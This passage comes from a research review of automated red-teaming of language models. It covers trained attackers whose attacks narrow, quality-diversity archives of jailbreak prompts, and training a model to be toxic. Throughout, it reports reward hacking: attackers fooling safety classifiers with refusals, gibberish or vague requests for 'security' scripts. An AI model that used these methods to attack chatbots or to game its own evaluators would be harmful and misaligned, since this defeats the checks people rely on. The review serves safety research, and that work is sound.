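| Successful attacks at iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacks narrowed sooner against a frozen target. Training the target delayed the narrowing by about six iterations, but by iteration 24 the co-trained attacker's attacks had become just as narrow. The half-rate attacker kept more variety, partly because it had learned less. When between 40% and 50% of attacks succeeded, average retention was 0.93 in the co-trained arm, 0.75 at half rate and 0.68 with the frozen target.

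Success can also improve before variety falls. At iteration 8, the co-trained attacker broke 92% of the behaviors within eight tries, and its retention was still 1.105. Stopping training there would have produced an effective attacker with no measured loss of variety.

### Six possible causes

Tava tested six explanations for the narrowing:

- The target learns to refuse some attacks, which leaves fewer kinds that work.
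- Some kinds of attack succeed more often than others, even against an unchanging target and judge.
- The reward makes successful attacks more common, so the next batch contains more of them.
- Each update uses at most 512 attacks, and the selection favors some kinds.
- A few very large updates push the attacker into a narrow range.
- The measure is misleading, for instance because the attacks have grown longer.

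Attacks narrowed even in the frozen-target arm, so the target doesn't have to learn for this to happen. The limit of 512 attacks made little difference, because the selected attacks were as varied as the full set. Large updates were not the main cause, since the half-rate attacker lost 30% of its variety even though nearly all of its updates were small. Large early updates may still have made attacks narrow sooner in the frozen-target arm. Correcting for length raised final retention by only 0.05 to 0.14.

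The two remaining explanations, unequal success and a reward that reinforces it, are compatible. For each new attack, Tava found the most similar attack on the same behavior in the previous iteration. New attacks succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often when that earlier attack had succeeded than when it had failed. The difference appeared in all three arms and was about as large just after the target had learned as when the target had stayed the same.

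The most common four-word opening began 7% to 16% of the co-trained attacker's training prompts in iterations 7 to 11, and 83% to 88% in the last four iterations. Late in training, prompts with that opening succeeded 62% of the time. Other prompts still succeeded 52% of the time, though the attacker had mostly stopped writing them.

The change barely showed in a measure based on wording, the average difference in three-word sequences between attacks on the same behavior. It stayed within a few percent of its initial value in every arm because the attacks shared few such sequences from the start. An attacker with a bonus based on that measure could have collected nearly the whole bonus while its attacks converged.

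Tava did not establish what causes the unequal success. Some attacks may exploit a real weakness in the target. The judge may also be too lenient toward certain framings, and no person checked its decisions.

The comparison between arms is also limited because each had only one run. The co-trained and frozen-target arms had identical settings for the first two iterations, but their retention already differed by 0.16 at the second, so chance could account for part of the gap at iteration 12. Tava never changed the reward, so the claim that the reward amplifies small differences in success is a plausible inference.

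### How a small edge compounds

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this amplification could work. Suppose an attacker writes in two styles, using each half of the time. Style A succeeds 55% of the time and style B 45%. The average success and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the training method described earlier gives attacks an average weight of +0.1 in style A and −0.1 in style B.

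Suppose also that each update raises the logarithm of the odds of style A by half the difference between these weights. The odds then grow by a factor of exp(0.1), or about 11%, at every step. After *n* steps, style A's share is

$$s_n = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.1n}}$$

This gives 77% after 12 steps, 92% after 24 and 99% after 48. Style B works as well as before, but the attacker rarely uses it.

Halving the learning rate reduces the factor to exp(0.05), which slows style A's growth, but its share still reaches 77% after 24 steps and 92% after 48. A change in the target that removes style A's advantage for a few steps also only delays the growth, because the shares stay constant for those steps and then move apart again.

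A variety reward can stop the process. Suppose each style's reward falls by λ times its current share. The two styles become equally rewarding when

$$0.55 - \lambda s = 0.45 - \lambda(1 - s)$$

which gives *s* = ½ + 0.05/λ. With λ = 0.2, style A's share settles at 75%, and with λ = 1 it settles at 55%. This only works if the reward treats A and B as different styles. If an attacker can earn the same bonus by rewording style A as by switching to style B, the bonus cancels out of the comparison and style A's share grows as before.

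Real attackers choose among many more styles, and the gaps in success between those styles change during training. But the calculation fits the main pattern in Tava's arms, where changing the target or the learning rate delayed the narrowing. Tava also treats changes to the reward as the candidates for preventing it.

### Retraining the target and restarting the attacker

In *Active Attacks*, Yun and colleagues change the target much more. After each round, they train it to refuse the successful attacks collected so far, so those attacks no longer earn much reward. They then discard the attacker and start again from the untrained model. After five rounds, they train a final attacker to imitate the successful prompts from all the rounds.

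Their attackers learn with a GFlowNet, which aims to produce each prompt with the ideal probability under the KL-penalized objective instead of maximizing the average reward. This alone did not produce a wide range of harms. The prompts had embeddings that were fairly far apart, but the published examples all ask how to find out where someone lives. The examples from an attacker with a novelty bonus are also all on one topic, weaknesses in computer networks.

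Yun and colleagues therefore added a measure based on 11 categories of harm. It is the share of prompt pairs that a classifier puts in different categories. By this measure, retraining the target produced much more variety, and the resulting prompts covered six categories. The retraining added only about 6% to the training time.

A cross-test compares the two methods without relying on any measure of variety. The researchers trained one copy of a target on prompts from the ordinary GFlowNet and another on prompts from *Active Attacks*, then attacked each copy with the other method's prompts. Across four targets, the *Active Attacks* prompts succeeded 24% to 31% of the time on average, although results varied widely between runs, while the ordinary prompts succeeded less than 1% of the time. The pooled *Active Attacks* prompts evidently covered most of the attacks the ordinary GFlowNet had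 found, as well as others it had missed.

Even so, category counts can overstate variety when the classifier makes mistakes. In one published success, the attacker asks about the standard treatment for tetanus and the target gives an ordinary medical answer. Few people would consider this a sign that the target is unsafe, but the classifier put it under "specialized advice", one of the six categories.

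The results also do not show that any single attacker remained varied. Variety increased for about five rounds and then leveled off, but those figures combine the output of successive attackers. Each attacker may have narrowed as Tava's did, but around a different weakness. Yun and colleagues restart the attacker because it would otherwise keep returning to attacks it had already learned, so their method appears to work around narrowing more than prevent it.

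Training the target produced a weaker result in Tava, for at least two possible reasons. Tava's attacker continued from where it had left off, and each of the target's updates lasted only about 12 optimization steps. In the last four iterations, 57% to 65% of the co-trained attacker's training attacks still succeeded, so the attacks it used most kept earning reward.

Prompts from *Active Attacks* covered more kinds of harm than prompts from the ordinary GFlowNet, but they succeeded less often. Against the original targets, before any retraining, *Active Attacks* prompts succeeded 89% of the time on average, compared with 97% for the GFlowNet. A comparison based only on success rates would therefore have favored the GFlowNet.

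## An evolutionary search that fooled its own judge

The attackers described so far were language models whose weights changed during training. An evolutionary search keeps the models fixed and changes only a collection of prompts. It alters a stored prompt, tests the result, and keeps the new version if it scores higher. Because a judge assigns the scores, the search can raise them without finding real attacks, as happened in one well-known case.

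### An archive of attacks

A search that keeps only its best prompt ends with one attack. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a single harmfulness score can keep selecting the same family of attacks. Quality-diversity search looks instead for a collection of solutions that all perform well and differ from one another. It needs a fitness function *f*, which measures how good a solution *x* is, and a descriptor *d*, which records features such as topic or style. For each combination of features *z*, the search looks for

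$$x^*_z = \arg\max_{x \,:\, d(x) = z} f(x)$$

so a solution competes only with others that have the same features.

MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015, does this with a grid called an archive. It starts with random solutions, then repeatedly picks one from the archive, modifies it, and works out the new solution's fitness and cell. The new solution goes into that cell if it is empty or holds a solution with lower fitness.

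Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied this method to attacks on chatbots. Their grid crosses ten risk categories, such as fraud, with ten attack styles, such as role play or misspellings, which gives 100 cells. One step of the search works as follows:

1. The program picks a stored prompt at random. It also picks a destination cell, favoring cells whose attacks are still weak.
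2. A language model, Llama 2 70B, rewrites the prompt to fit the destination's risk category and then its attack style.
3. The program discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to the original's.
4. The target replies to the new prompt.
5. A judge compares this reply with the one that the cell's current prompt drew. The prompt behind the more harmful reply keeps the cell.

After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 classified about 92% of the archived prompts as successful against two Llama chatbots and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B.

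Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell before writing the prompt, so it doesn't need a classifier to sort prompts into cells. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of surprising AI behavior, describes how such a classifier can fail. A system called ACES filled a similar archive with programming puzzles, using one language model to write the puzzles and another to label the skills each required. In a test that began with only three puzzles, the writer added comments that falsely described simple code as needing advanced skills. The labeler copied these descriptions, and most of the cells filled up with mislabeled puzzles. Rainbow Teaming has no labeler that could make this mistake, but its replacement rule never checks whether a prompt fits its cell.

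A full grid is therefore weak evidence of variety. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the wording filter in step 3, the success rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 92% to 99%. Self-BLEU, the measure of repeated wording, rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search reused effective prompts in many cells.

Even a varied archive does not cover all of a model's weaknesses. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse the prompts from 12 archives. Prompts from three other archives then succeeded 0.3% of the time, down from 92%, but a new search against the retrained model still reached a 39% success rate.

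### A classifier as the fitness function

The comparison in step 5 was added to fix a flaw in the method. At first, a prompt's fitness was the probability, according to a classifier, that the reply was unsafe. Mikayel Samvelyan, the paper's first author, told Dharna and colleagues that the method "ended up jailbreaking the evaluator". He said the rewriting produced prompts so unlike ordinary text that they confused the classifier as well as the target. The classifier rated safe replies as unsafe, so the search kept the prompts that produced them, and the archive filled with useless attacks.

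The grid may have contributed because its cells for misspellings, slang and uncommon dialects required the search to produce unusual text, on which a classifier is probably least reliable.

The team also ran an ablation, changing one component of the search to see what it contributed. They tested two versions against Llama 2-chat 7B. One used the comparison judge, and the other replaced a cell's prompt whenever Llama Guard, a safety classifier, gave the new reply a higher probability of being unsafe. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a doctoral thesis that repeats the experiment, reports that the Llama Guard version had the higher success rate when Llama Guard judged the replies but the lower one when GPT-4 did. The researchers also thought its prompts looked worse. They call the result a sign of reward hacking, though they plot the success rates without giving exact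 values.

Neither version of the search had selected prompts based on GPT-4's judgments, so GPT-4's count is a fairer comparison of the two, although GPT-4 also makes mistakes.

The score-based version also stopped improving. It soon pushed Llama Guard's probabilities close to 1.0, and after that it rarely replaced a prompt. A new prompt must score higher than the one already in its cell, so a prompt that scores 0.999 is almost impossible to replace. Stretching the top of the scale, as the DeepMind team's logarithmic reward did, would not change which of two scores is higher. The order of scores near 1.0 may also mean little, because training a classifier to separate safe replies from unsafe ones does not require it to rank two clearly unsafe replies.

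Under this rule, a false positive near the maximum is almost permanent, because a real attack with a slightly lower score cannot replace it. Each iteration handles at least 16 prompts, so a full run proposes at least 32,000. The wording filter removes about a quarter of them, which leaves an average of roughly 240 candidates per cell. If one candidate in 100 draws a harmless reply that the classifier scores near 1.0, a cell has about a 91% chance (1 − 0.99²⁴⁰) of receiving at least one such candidate. The classifier can therefore be wrong about many of the replies that the search selects, even if it scores 99% of ordinary replies correctly.

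### Why comparing replies worked better

In the repaired version, Llama 2 70B compares two replies and picks the more harmful one. The program repeats the comparison several times, with the replies in both orders, and takes the majority answer. Samvelyan and colleagues give two reasons for preferring this judge. Earlier research had found that language models' judgments match people's more often when the models compare two answers than when they grade one. A comparison also has no maximum score, so a more harmful reply can always win.

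The second reason matters because it lets the search correct its mistakes. Suppose that false successes reach a cell at rate *f* and real ones at rate *r*, and that the judge picks the wrong reply with probability *e* each time it compares the two kinds. In the long run, the share of cells that hold a false success is

$$\frac{f e}{f e + r(1 - e)}$$

If real and false successes arrive equally often and the judge errs in 10% of comparisons, false successes end up holding 10% of the cells. With a capped score, where the first prompt to reach the maximum keeps the cell, they would hold 50%. If false successes arrive five times as often as real ones, they hold 36% of the cells under comparison and 83% under the capped score. Comparison helps in both cases, but it leaves many useless prompts when real attacks are rare.

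This calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If the judge always mistakes a particular kind of harmless reply for a harmful one, that kind of reply will keep its cell under either system.

The ablation also can't show how much of the improvement came from comparison, because the two versions differed in other ways. Llama 2 70B is a large general-purpose model, while Llama Guard is a specialized classifier. The comparison judge gave several votes on each pair and saw only the replies, whereas Llama Guard normally reads the user's message as well. According to Samvelyan, strange prompts confused the classifier. Such prompts at least can't directly confuse a judge that never sees them. ACES used a similar fix, hiding the writer's comments from the labeler. A cleaner experiment would have used Llama 2 70B in both versions, with the same input, once to score single replies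 and once to compare pairs.

### What could fool a comparison judge

A comparison judge is still a proxy. Gao and colleagues' reward models were trained on comparisons, and optimizing against them eventually lowered the gold score. If a judge's choices follow a consistent ranking, a search that keeps the winners optimizes for that ranking, including any errors in it.

The instructions to the Rainbow Teaming judge list offensive phrases, incitement and step-by-step instructions as signs of harm, and refusals, warnings and safer suggestions as signs of safety. A search that exploited these criteria would probably find replies that sound menacing and come in numbered steps but contain nothing a criminal could use. The judge also isn't given the prompts, so it can't check whether a reply answers the request or fits the cell's risk category, and a reply about terrorism could win a cell meant for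 fraud.

The judge must also name a winner when both replies are harmless, so the prompt in a cell can be replaced repeatedly without the cell ever containing a successful attack. Samvelyan and colleagues treat the steady replacements in the comparison version as evidence that the prompts kept improving, but an inconsistent judge would also produce them.

These are predictions, and the study did not test them directly. It does include several checks on the archives that the comparison judge built. One used Llama 2-chat 7B with three different sets of standing instructions:

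| Standing instructions | Success by GPT-4's count | Success by Llama Guard's count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 95% |
| Be helpful | 82% | 93% |
| Be helpful and safe | 51% | 74% |

The counts are nearly equal for the easiest target and differ by 23 percentage points for the hardest. False successes could explain this, since they make up a larger share of an archive when real successes are scarce. But Llama Guard may also be more likely to label borderline replies harmful, and a cautious target may give more such replies.

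Human labels were more reassuring. Four of the researchers labeled 100 replies from a mixture of archives without knowing the expected success rate. On average they labeled 70% as harmful, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and 77% for Llama Guard. They agreed with one another on 83% of the replies, with GPT-4 on 81%, and with Llama Guard on 78%.

These figures are enough to estimate each judge's precision. Llama Guard and the average annotator disagreed on 22 replies, and Llama Guard labeled 7 more replies harmful overall. So it labeled about 14.5 replies harmful that the annotator did not, and missed about 7.5 that the annotator labeled harmful. The annotator agreed with about 62.5 of Llama Guard's 77 harmful labels, a precision of 81%. The same calculation gives 89% for GPT-4 and 88% for a second annotator. By this test, GPT-4 was about as reliable as another person, and most of the archived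 successes were real.

The results were worse when the same judge guided the search and measured its success, and judged outputs without comparing them. For prompts about cyberattacks, a pair of language models labeled each output malicious or benign. They counted every prompt in the archives for four targets as a success. Human experts accepted 94% and 92% for two of the targets and 80% for each of the other two. Because the automatic score was 100% for all four targets, it also hid the differences between them.

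The choice of judge mattered most in a test on 100 specific harmful behaviors from a public benchmark. Out of 1,000 prompts, Llama Guard classified 66 as successful, while the benchmark's own classifier counted 8. Without human labels, it is impossible to know which count was closer to the truth, but the target would look much more vulnerable in a report that gave only the first count than in one that gave only the second.

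### How later searches choose their winners

According to Samvelyan, Rainbow Teaming helped test and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models. But some later searches went back to scoring replies one at a time.

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) did so for speed. Its archive stores many prompts in each cell, and comparing every new prompt with every stored one would take too long. The fitness is again a probability of "unsafe", this time from Llama-Guard-3-1B, a one-billion-parameter classifier. Any prompt that scores above 0.6 stays. A new prompt no longer has to beat a stored one, so the search doesn't stall near 1.0. But a false positive above the threshold also stays, and no later prompt can remove it.

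Dang and colleagues check the results with a second judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, which they call independent. It is a larger model from the same family, so it may share some of the smaller judge's errors. The search keeps only prompts that the smaller judge has scored above 0.6, but the larger judge still rejected many of them. Under the larger judge, the standard version's success rate ranged from 40% to 89% across four targets and six sets of starting prompts. When the researchers took just the highest-scoring prompt from each cell, the range rose to between 66% and 97%. The smaller judge's scores therefore predict the larger judge's verdicts, which could be because both judges are accurate or because they make the same errors.

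RainbowPlus did far better than Dang and colleagues' own run of Rainbow Teaming by the larger judge's count. Against Ministral 8B, for example, it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 54%. Part of this gain is probably real, because RainbowPlus tries 20 rewrites in each iteration. But in the 2024 ablation, the version guided by Llama Guard also did better by Llama Guard's count and did worse by GPT-4's. The main results for RainbowPlus include no count from an unrelated judge or from people, and Dang and colleagues do not mention judge error among the limitations.

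They also compared RainbowPlus with nine other attack methods on 400 harmful requests. RainbowPlus averaged 81.1% across 12 targets, while the next best method, AutoDAN-Turbo, averaged 77.2%. The other methods' figures for the ten open models came from earlier publications, so different judges may have scored the two methods. The four-point gap is much smaller than the disagreements between judges in the Rainbow Teaming study.

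Searches from 2026 vary in how they handle the judge. *T-MAP* (2026) attacks agents that use software tools. A language model judges whether the agent's whole sequence of actions achieved the harmful goal. Harmless replies that sound dangerous should be less of a problem because the judge has access to what the tools did. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) evolves attack strategies but does not yet use a public benchmark's standard evaluation tools, leaving that to future versions.

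*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) compares successive versions of Google's Gemma models using MAP-Elites. A single judge, Llama 3.1 8B, labels each reply for refusal, harm and relevance, and a fixed rule turns the labels into a score from 0 to 1. A harmful reply on the wrong subject scores 0.7, which is enough to count as a success. The same judge guides the search and scores the attacks when the researchers replay them on other models. They chose this design to make scores consistent and reproducible, but it would have missed the problem in the Rainbow Teaming ablation, where the score-based search looked better until GPT-4 counted the successes.

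## The same attacker trained under different judges

The Rainbow Teaming ablation changed several things about the judge at once. Another 2024 study changed only the judge that supplied the reward. A 2026 study at NVIDIA changed the judge along with several other parts of the training, and hacking then decreased.

### Sampling attacks in proportion to reward

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained the attackers in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* as generative flow networks (GFlowNets), the method Yun and colleagues later built on. A GFlowNet is trained to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. If one prompt has a reward of 2 and another a reward of 1, a perfectly trained attacker writes the first twice as often but still writes both.

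The reward for a prompt *x* is

$$R(x) = s(x)^{1/\beta} \; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

where *s*(*x*) is the judge's score, averaged as a geometric mean over several replies from the target. The other factor is the probability that the attacker's starting model gives the prompt, which favors natural language. Lee and colleagues set β to 0.1 and γ to 1, so the judge's score counts to the tenth power. A prompt that scores 0.9 has about 58 times the reward of an equally natural prompt that scores 0.6.

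Training reduces the quantity

$$\big(\log Z + \log p(x) - \log R(x)\big)^2$$

where *p*(*x*) is the attacker's probability of writing *x* and *Z* is a number that the training also learns. This quantity is zero for every prompt only if *p*(*x*) = *R*(*x*)/*Z*, which is the proportional rule. The attacker can apply the formula to any prompt, including ones it wrote long ago, so it can keep learning from a stored collection of earlier attacks.

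The results depended heavily on β, so Lee and colleagues added another stage. They collected the prompts that had scored above 0.7 and to which the starting model assigned a reasonably high probability, then trained a fresh attacker to imitate them all equally. Against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google chatbot, this raised the success rate from 12% to 85%.

Proportional sampling remedies narrow success but not false success. If the judge gives a harmless reply 0.96 and a harmful one 0.90, the prompt that produced the harmless reply receives almost twice the reward. Both prompts pass the 0.7 threshold, so the final attacker learns to imitate both.

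### A hate-speech classifier that flagged refusals

Lee and colleagues used two judges. For GPT-2 and Dolly, which had no safety training, they used a hate-speech classifier based on RoBERTa, a language model for analyzing text. For three chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests, they used Llama Guard. They explain this choice in an appendix by showing what happened when they trained a GFlowNet attacker against one of those chatbots, Llama-2-7b-chat, with the RoBERTa classifier as judge.

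The appendix gives four examples. Three prompts ask for ways to harm groups with made-up names, and the fourth asks for a video about Nazis. The chatbot refuses all four in nearly the same words. The RoBERTa classifier scored these exchanges at 0.90, 0.96, 0.90 and 0.72, while Llama Guard scored none of them above 0.02. The judges read the prompt together with the reply, and the refusals repeat much of the request, so the violent or hateful words were probably enough to trigger the RoBERTa classifier. Its developers trained it to detect online hate, not to judge whether a chatbot has complied with a request.

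Two other training methods hacked the same classifier when attacking both Llama-2-7b-chat and Gemma-2b-it: REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning with no reward for variety, and Hong and colleagues' novelty bonus. Three quite different methods exploited the classifier, so it was probably at fault.

Under Llama Guard, the same three methods produced very different attackers. Against Gemma-2b-it, REINFORCE succeeded 98% of the time with nearly identical prompts, and the GFlowNet attacker succeeded 85% of the time with varied ones. The attacker with the novelty bonus never succeeded, and none of its prompts scored above 0.2 against either chatbot. Because the choice of judge affected whether an attacker's successes were real, researchers who had used only the RoBERTa classifier might have wrongly concluded that the novelty-bonus attacker worked.

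The target matters too, because a judge that is adequate for one target can be useless for another. Lee and colleagues kept the RoBERTa classifier for GPT-2 and Dolly, and most of the published replies that it flagged from those models are openly hateful or violent. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful replies and 5% of harmless ones. If half of a target's replies are harmful, about 95% of the flagged replies are harmful. If only 1% of its replies are harmful, about 15% of the flagged replies are, and training mostly rewards the attacker for replies that the judge flagged by mistake.

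Lee and colleagues say that using Llama Guard mitigates the hacking, and they give examples. Llama Guard scored six successes against Gemma-2b-it between 0.83 and 0.97, and six against Llama-2-7b-chat between 0.71 and 0.97. It scored the one refusal listed for each chatbot only 0.08 and 0.02, so it seems to avoid the RoBERTa classifier's most obvious mistake.

But several of the successes are mild or confused. In one, the chatbot gives advice on growing marijuana in a garden, which is legal in some places. In another, which scored 0.89, it describes a business selling canisters of "alcohol oil" at an airport. The chatbot complied both times, but few people would call the results serious safety failures, so a judge that recognizes refusals can still overrate harmless compliance.

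The appendix gives no rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The study also used Llama Guard both to train the attackers and to grade them. An attacker could have hacked this judge by finding a prompt that Llama Guard flags whatever the target replies, but the study's transfer tests make this unlikely for REINFORCE. Such a prompt should have succeeded against every model, whereas REINFORCE's nearly identical prompts succeeded 91% of the time against one other model and never against nine more. Llama Guard's verdicts evidently depended on the replies, but this does not show that the verdicts were correct.

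### When a better judge is not enough

A newer version of Llama Guard did not prevent hacking by itself. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a GFlowNet attacker with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. When the judge's score was the only reward, neither version found a successful attack. Both wrote gibberish, which such classifiers often score at about 0.2 to 0.3. The researchers then gave no reward to any prompt whose seven least likely tokens were, on average, too improbable under a reference model. With this filter and the same judge, the two versions found 67 and 108 distinct successful attacks.

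Sampling in proportion to reward can make this problem worse, because there are many more gibberish strings than sentences. If a million gibberish prompts score 0.2 and a thousand real attacks score 0.9, the real attacks have only 0.4% of the total reward, so even a perfectly trained GFlowNet would write gibberish nearly all the time. Raising the scores to the tenth power, as Lee and colleagues did, would give the real attacks more than 99.9% of the total, but it would also favor any false positive with a very high score.

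The gibberish wasted the training, but it did not inflate the success rate, because its scores stayed below the 0.5 needed to count as a success.

To check the successes, Kwon and colleagues rescored the attacks with ShieldGemma, a classifier not used in training. The ordinary GFlowNet's success rate fell from 94% to 91%, while their improved version's rose from 93% to 94%. Most of these successes therefore did not depend on quirks of Llama Guard 3, although the two classifiers may share some errors. Rainbow Teaming's rate appears to have fallen from 66% to 2%, but another table in the study lists 38 successes among 1,024 Rainbow Teaming prompts, or 3.7%, so the 66% figure may be a mistake.

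The amount of hacking may also depend on how strongly training rewards high scores. *DiveR-CT* (2024) describes an attacker that gets no extra reward once its score passes a set threshold. When the researchers rescored its attacks with a second classifier, it did better than attackers trained to maximize the score. Rescoring also lowered the success rate more in runs that had aimed for higher scores. This fits Gao and colleagues' account of over-optimization, but the second classifier was built to detect offensive language in Danish, so its results on English text are weak evidence.

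Even without reward hacking, the choice of judge changes what an attacker finds. When the *DiveR-CT* team switched to Llama Guard 2 for the reward, their attacker began to find cybersecurity attacks. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama Guard 3 with another safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, using the same attacker and target models. Training with Llama Guard produced more successful but less varied attacks in Turkish, and the reverse in English. The paper reports no human check of the replies, so a higher success rate could mean a better attacker or a more lenient judge. The same doubt applies to the success rates of 82% and 87% that Yun and colleagues report after replacing Llama Guard with a classifier called HarmAug-Guard, as measured by HarmAug-Guard itself.

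### Many goals, with a rubric for each

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) wanted an attacker that could pursue any goal stated in plain language, even if no classifier existed for it. They took their goals from garak, an open-source tool for testing language models. Garak includes detectors, which are programs that check a reply for a particular kind of bad behavior.

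They trained one attacker, based on the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, on 15 goals such as provoking insults, threats or profanity. For each goal, a much larger model prepared three things:

- specific examples of the goal
- ways to disguise a request
- a rubric of five yes-or-no questions for deciding whether a reply had achieved the goal

Combining the examples and disguises gave 36,220 different instructions for the attacker. During training, a language model applied the rubric to each of the target's replies. In the most successful setup, the target was also the judge. The attacker received a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one, and −0.2 for output in the wrong format.

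The best attacker succeeded 85% of the time on the goals used in training, up from 34% before training. On goals it had not seen, such as getting a target to write malware, it succeeded 29% of the time, up from 21%. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 38% on the unseen goals.

The gain was 51 percentage points on familiar goals and 8 on unfamiliar ones. Part of this gap is expected because new goals are harder, but the scoring method also changed. A larger language model scored the familiar goals with the same rubrics used in training, while garak's detectors scored the unfamiliar ones. Some of the 51 points could therefore come from the attacker learning what satisfies the rubrics. On some unfamiliar goals, success peaked after one pass through the training data, while success on familiar goals kept rising until the third. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the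 attacker was overfitting to its training goals, but overfitting to the judge would produce the same pattern.

The trained attackers' successful attacks were slightly less varied than the untrained model's, as measured by average similarity of meaning. The researchers then added a reward for differing from a fixed set of the untrained model's attacks. In one setup, this increased variety and success on unfamiliar goals but slightly reduced success on familiar ones. In the setup that had worked best without this reward, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded even on familiar goals.

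The researchers call the collapse inexplicable, but the design suggests a possible cause. As with Hong and colleagues' bonuses, a failed attack could still earn the variety reward. That reward also compared each attack only with the fixed set, so an attacker could earn it repeatedly with one unusual kind of output. The description of these runs gives the reward for success as 0.2, compared with 1 in the main experiments. If that isn't a misprint, the variety reward could easily have outweighed the reward for success.

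### What could have reduced the hacking

Padmakumar and colleagues report no "significant examples of reward hacking" in the attacker trained on many goals. They saw more reward hacking in earlier runs, where each attacker had a single goal and one of garak's detectors supplied the reward directly. Those attackers also wrote simpler attacks.

The earlier runs produced two clear hacks. The attacker sometimes copied the sample attack when its instructions included one. When the goal was to get malware, the attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script "for security purposes". The detector checked only whether the reply contained code, so an ordinary script counted as malware.

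The researchers credit the detailed instructions and the varied judging for the improvement. But several things changed between the two sets of runs:

| | Earlier runs | Later runs |
|---|---|---|
| Goals per attacker | 1 | 15 |
| Source of reward | Fixed detector | Language model with a rubric for each goal |
| Instructions | Detailed and varied, some with a sample attack | Detailed and varied, with no sample attack |
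| Reward hacking | Some clear cases | No significant cases found |

Removing the sample attack may have helped, because the attacker then had nothing to copy. Detailed instructions cannot be the whole explanation, because the earlier attackers also had them.

The better judge is a more plausible cause. A rubric for malicious behavior should reject many harmless scripts that a code detector accepts. Lee and colleagues' ablation also supports this, because changing only the judge reduced the hacking, but it compared two classifiers and did not test rubrics.

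Training on many goals could help in a more limited way. Asking vaguely for a script gets no reward when the goal is to provoke an insult, so the trick is less useful overall. However, the attacker's instructions include its goal, so it could learn a separate trick for each one. Variety also offers little protection if some style of reply makes the shared language-model judge answer "yes" to almost any rubric, because the attacker can exploit that on all 15 goals.

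To separate these explanations, researchers could train one attacker on a single goal with a rubric and another on many goals with a fixed detector for each. If the rubric matters most, only the first attacker should show little hacking. Padmakumar and colleagues report neither experiment, and each of their results comes from a single run because their computing power was limited.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that malware was one of the unseen goals in the later experiment. The later attacker was never rewarded for it, so it had no chance to learn the old trick, and the trick's absence is only weak evidence that the new reward resists hacking. New hacks would be more likely to appear on the 15 training goals, where the attacker had practiced against the rubrics.

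### How closely the researchers looked

Padmakumar and colleagues searched for hacking by reading samples of the attacks. They do not say how many they read or how they chose them, and the two examples they publish from the later attacker both concern unseen goals. Reading samples can reveal obvious tricks but can easily miss uncommon ones. If someone reads 30 randomly chosen attacks and finds no hacking, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. A reply that narrowly satisfies a rubric is also harder to notice than a request for an unspecified script.

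The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in their measurements. They did not use human evaluation, partly because judging the unseen goals takes specialist knowledge. In some cases the target refused the exact request but supplied related code, which the detector could count as a success. In others, the target wrote the requested code in a programming language the detector did not recognize, which counted as a failure. The success rates on unseen goals could therefore be too high or too low.

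Before training, the team compared the judgments of three language models, each using its own rubrics, with those of garak's detectors on old data. All three agreed with the detectors to a similar degree. This was a reasonable way to choose a judge, but it did not test for hacking, because old data may contain few of the misleading replies that training rewards.

*Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025), which describes an attacker trained to hold whole conversations, checked its results more thoroughly. It treats reward hacking as a basic risk of imperfect judges. It scored the final attacks with a separate judge, GPT-4o, and found substantial agreement between automated scores and human ratings. The NVIDIA team could easily have made a similar check. Their training goals also came from garak, so they could have used its detectors to recheck the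 85% success rate without relying on the rubrics.

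## A model trained to be toxic

In the cases so far, one model wrote the prompts and another wrote the harmful replies. In 2026 Fang and colleagues instead trained a model to write the harmful text itself, to supply toxic examples for testing and training other models' safeguards. The model began to repeat a few toxic themes and ignore the prompt, and they report that a small change to the reward model reduced the problem. OpenAI had accidentally trained a comparable model seven years earlier, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues describe in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019).

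### Constitutional AI in reverse

Fang and colleagues inverted a method that Anthropic had developed to make chatbots harmless. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues gave a language model a list of written principles, called a constitution. The model criticized and revised its own replies using these principles, and the researchers trained a model on the revised replies. A language model then picked the less harmful reply from each of many thousands of pairs. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used its scores as the reward when training the chatbot with reinforcement learning.

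Fang and colleagues kept this sequence but replaced the principles with four kinds of harm: encouraging illegal or unethical acts, hateful language, encouraging dangerous behavior, and deception. Their training had four stages:

1. Llama3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, answered 30,000 prompts chosen to provoke harm. It then criticized and rewrote each answer four times, looking each time for ways to make it more harmful.
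2. The researchers trained the same model to imitate about 8,000 of the rewritten answers. This produced the supervised model.
3. Llama3-70B, a larger model from the same family, ranked different versions of the answers by toxicity and coherence. A separate reward model learned from about 8,000 ranked pairs.
4. Reinforcement learning on 8,000 prompts raised the supervised model's score from the reward model.

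Llama3-70B also rated each reply from 1 to 5 for each of the four harms, and the average of these ratings was the toxicity score. It gave a separate rating from 1 to 5 for coherence, meaning how logical and relevant to the prompt the reply was.

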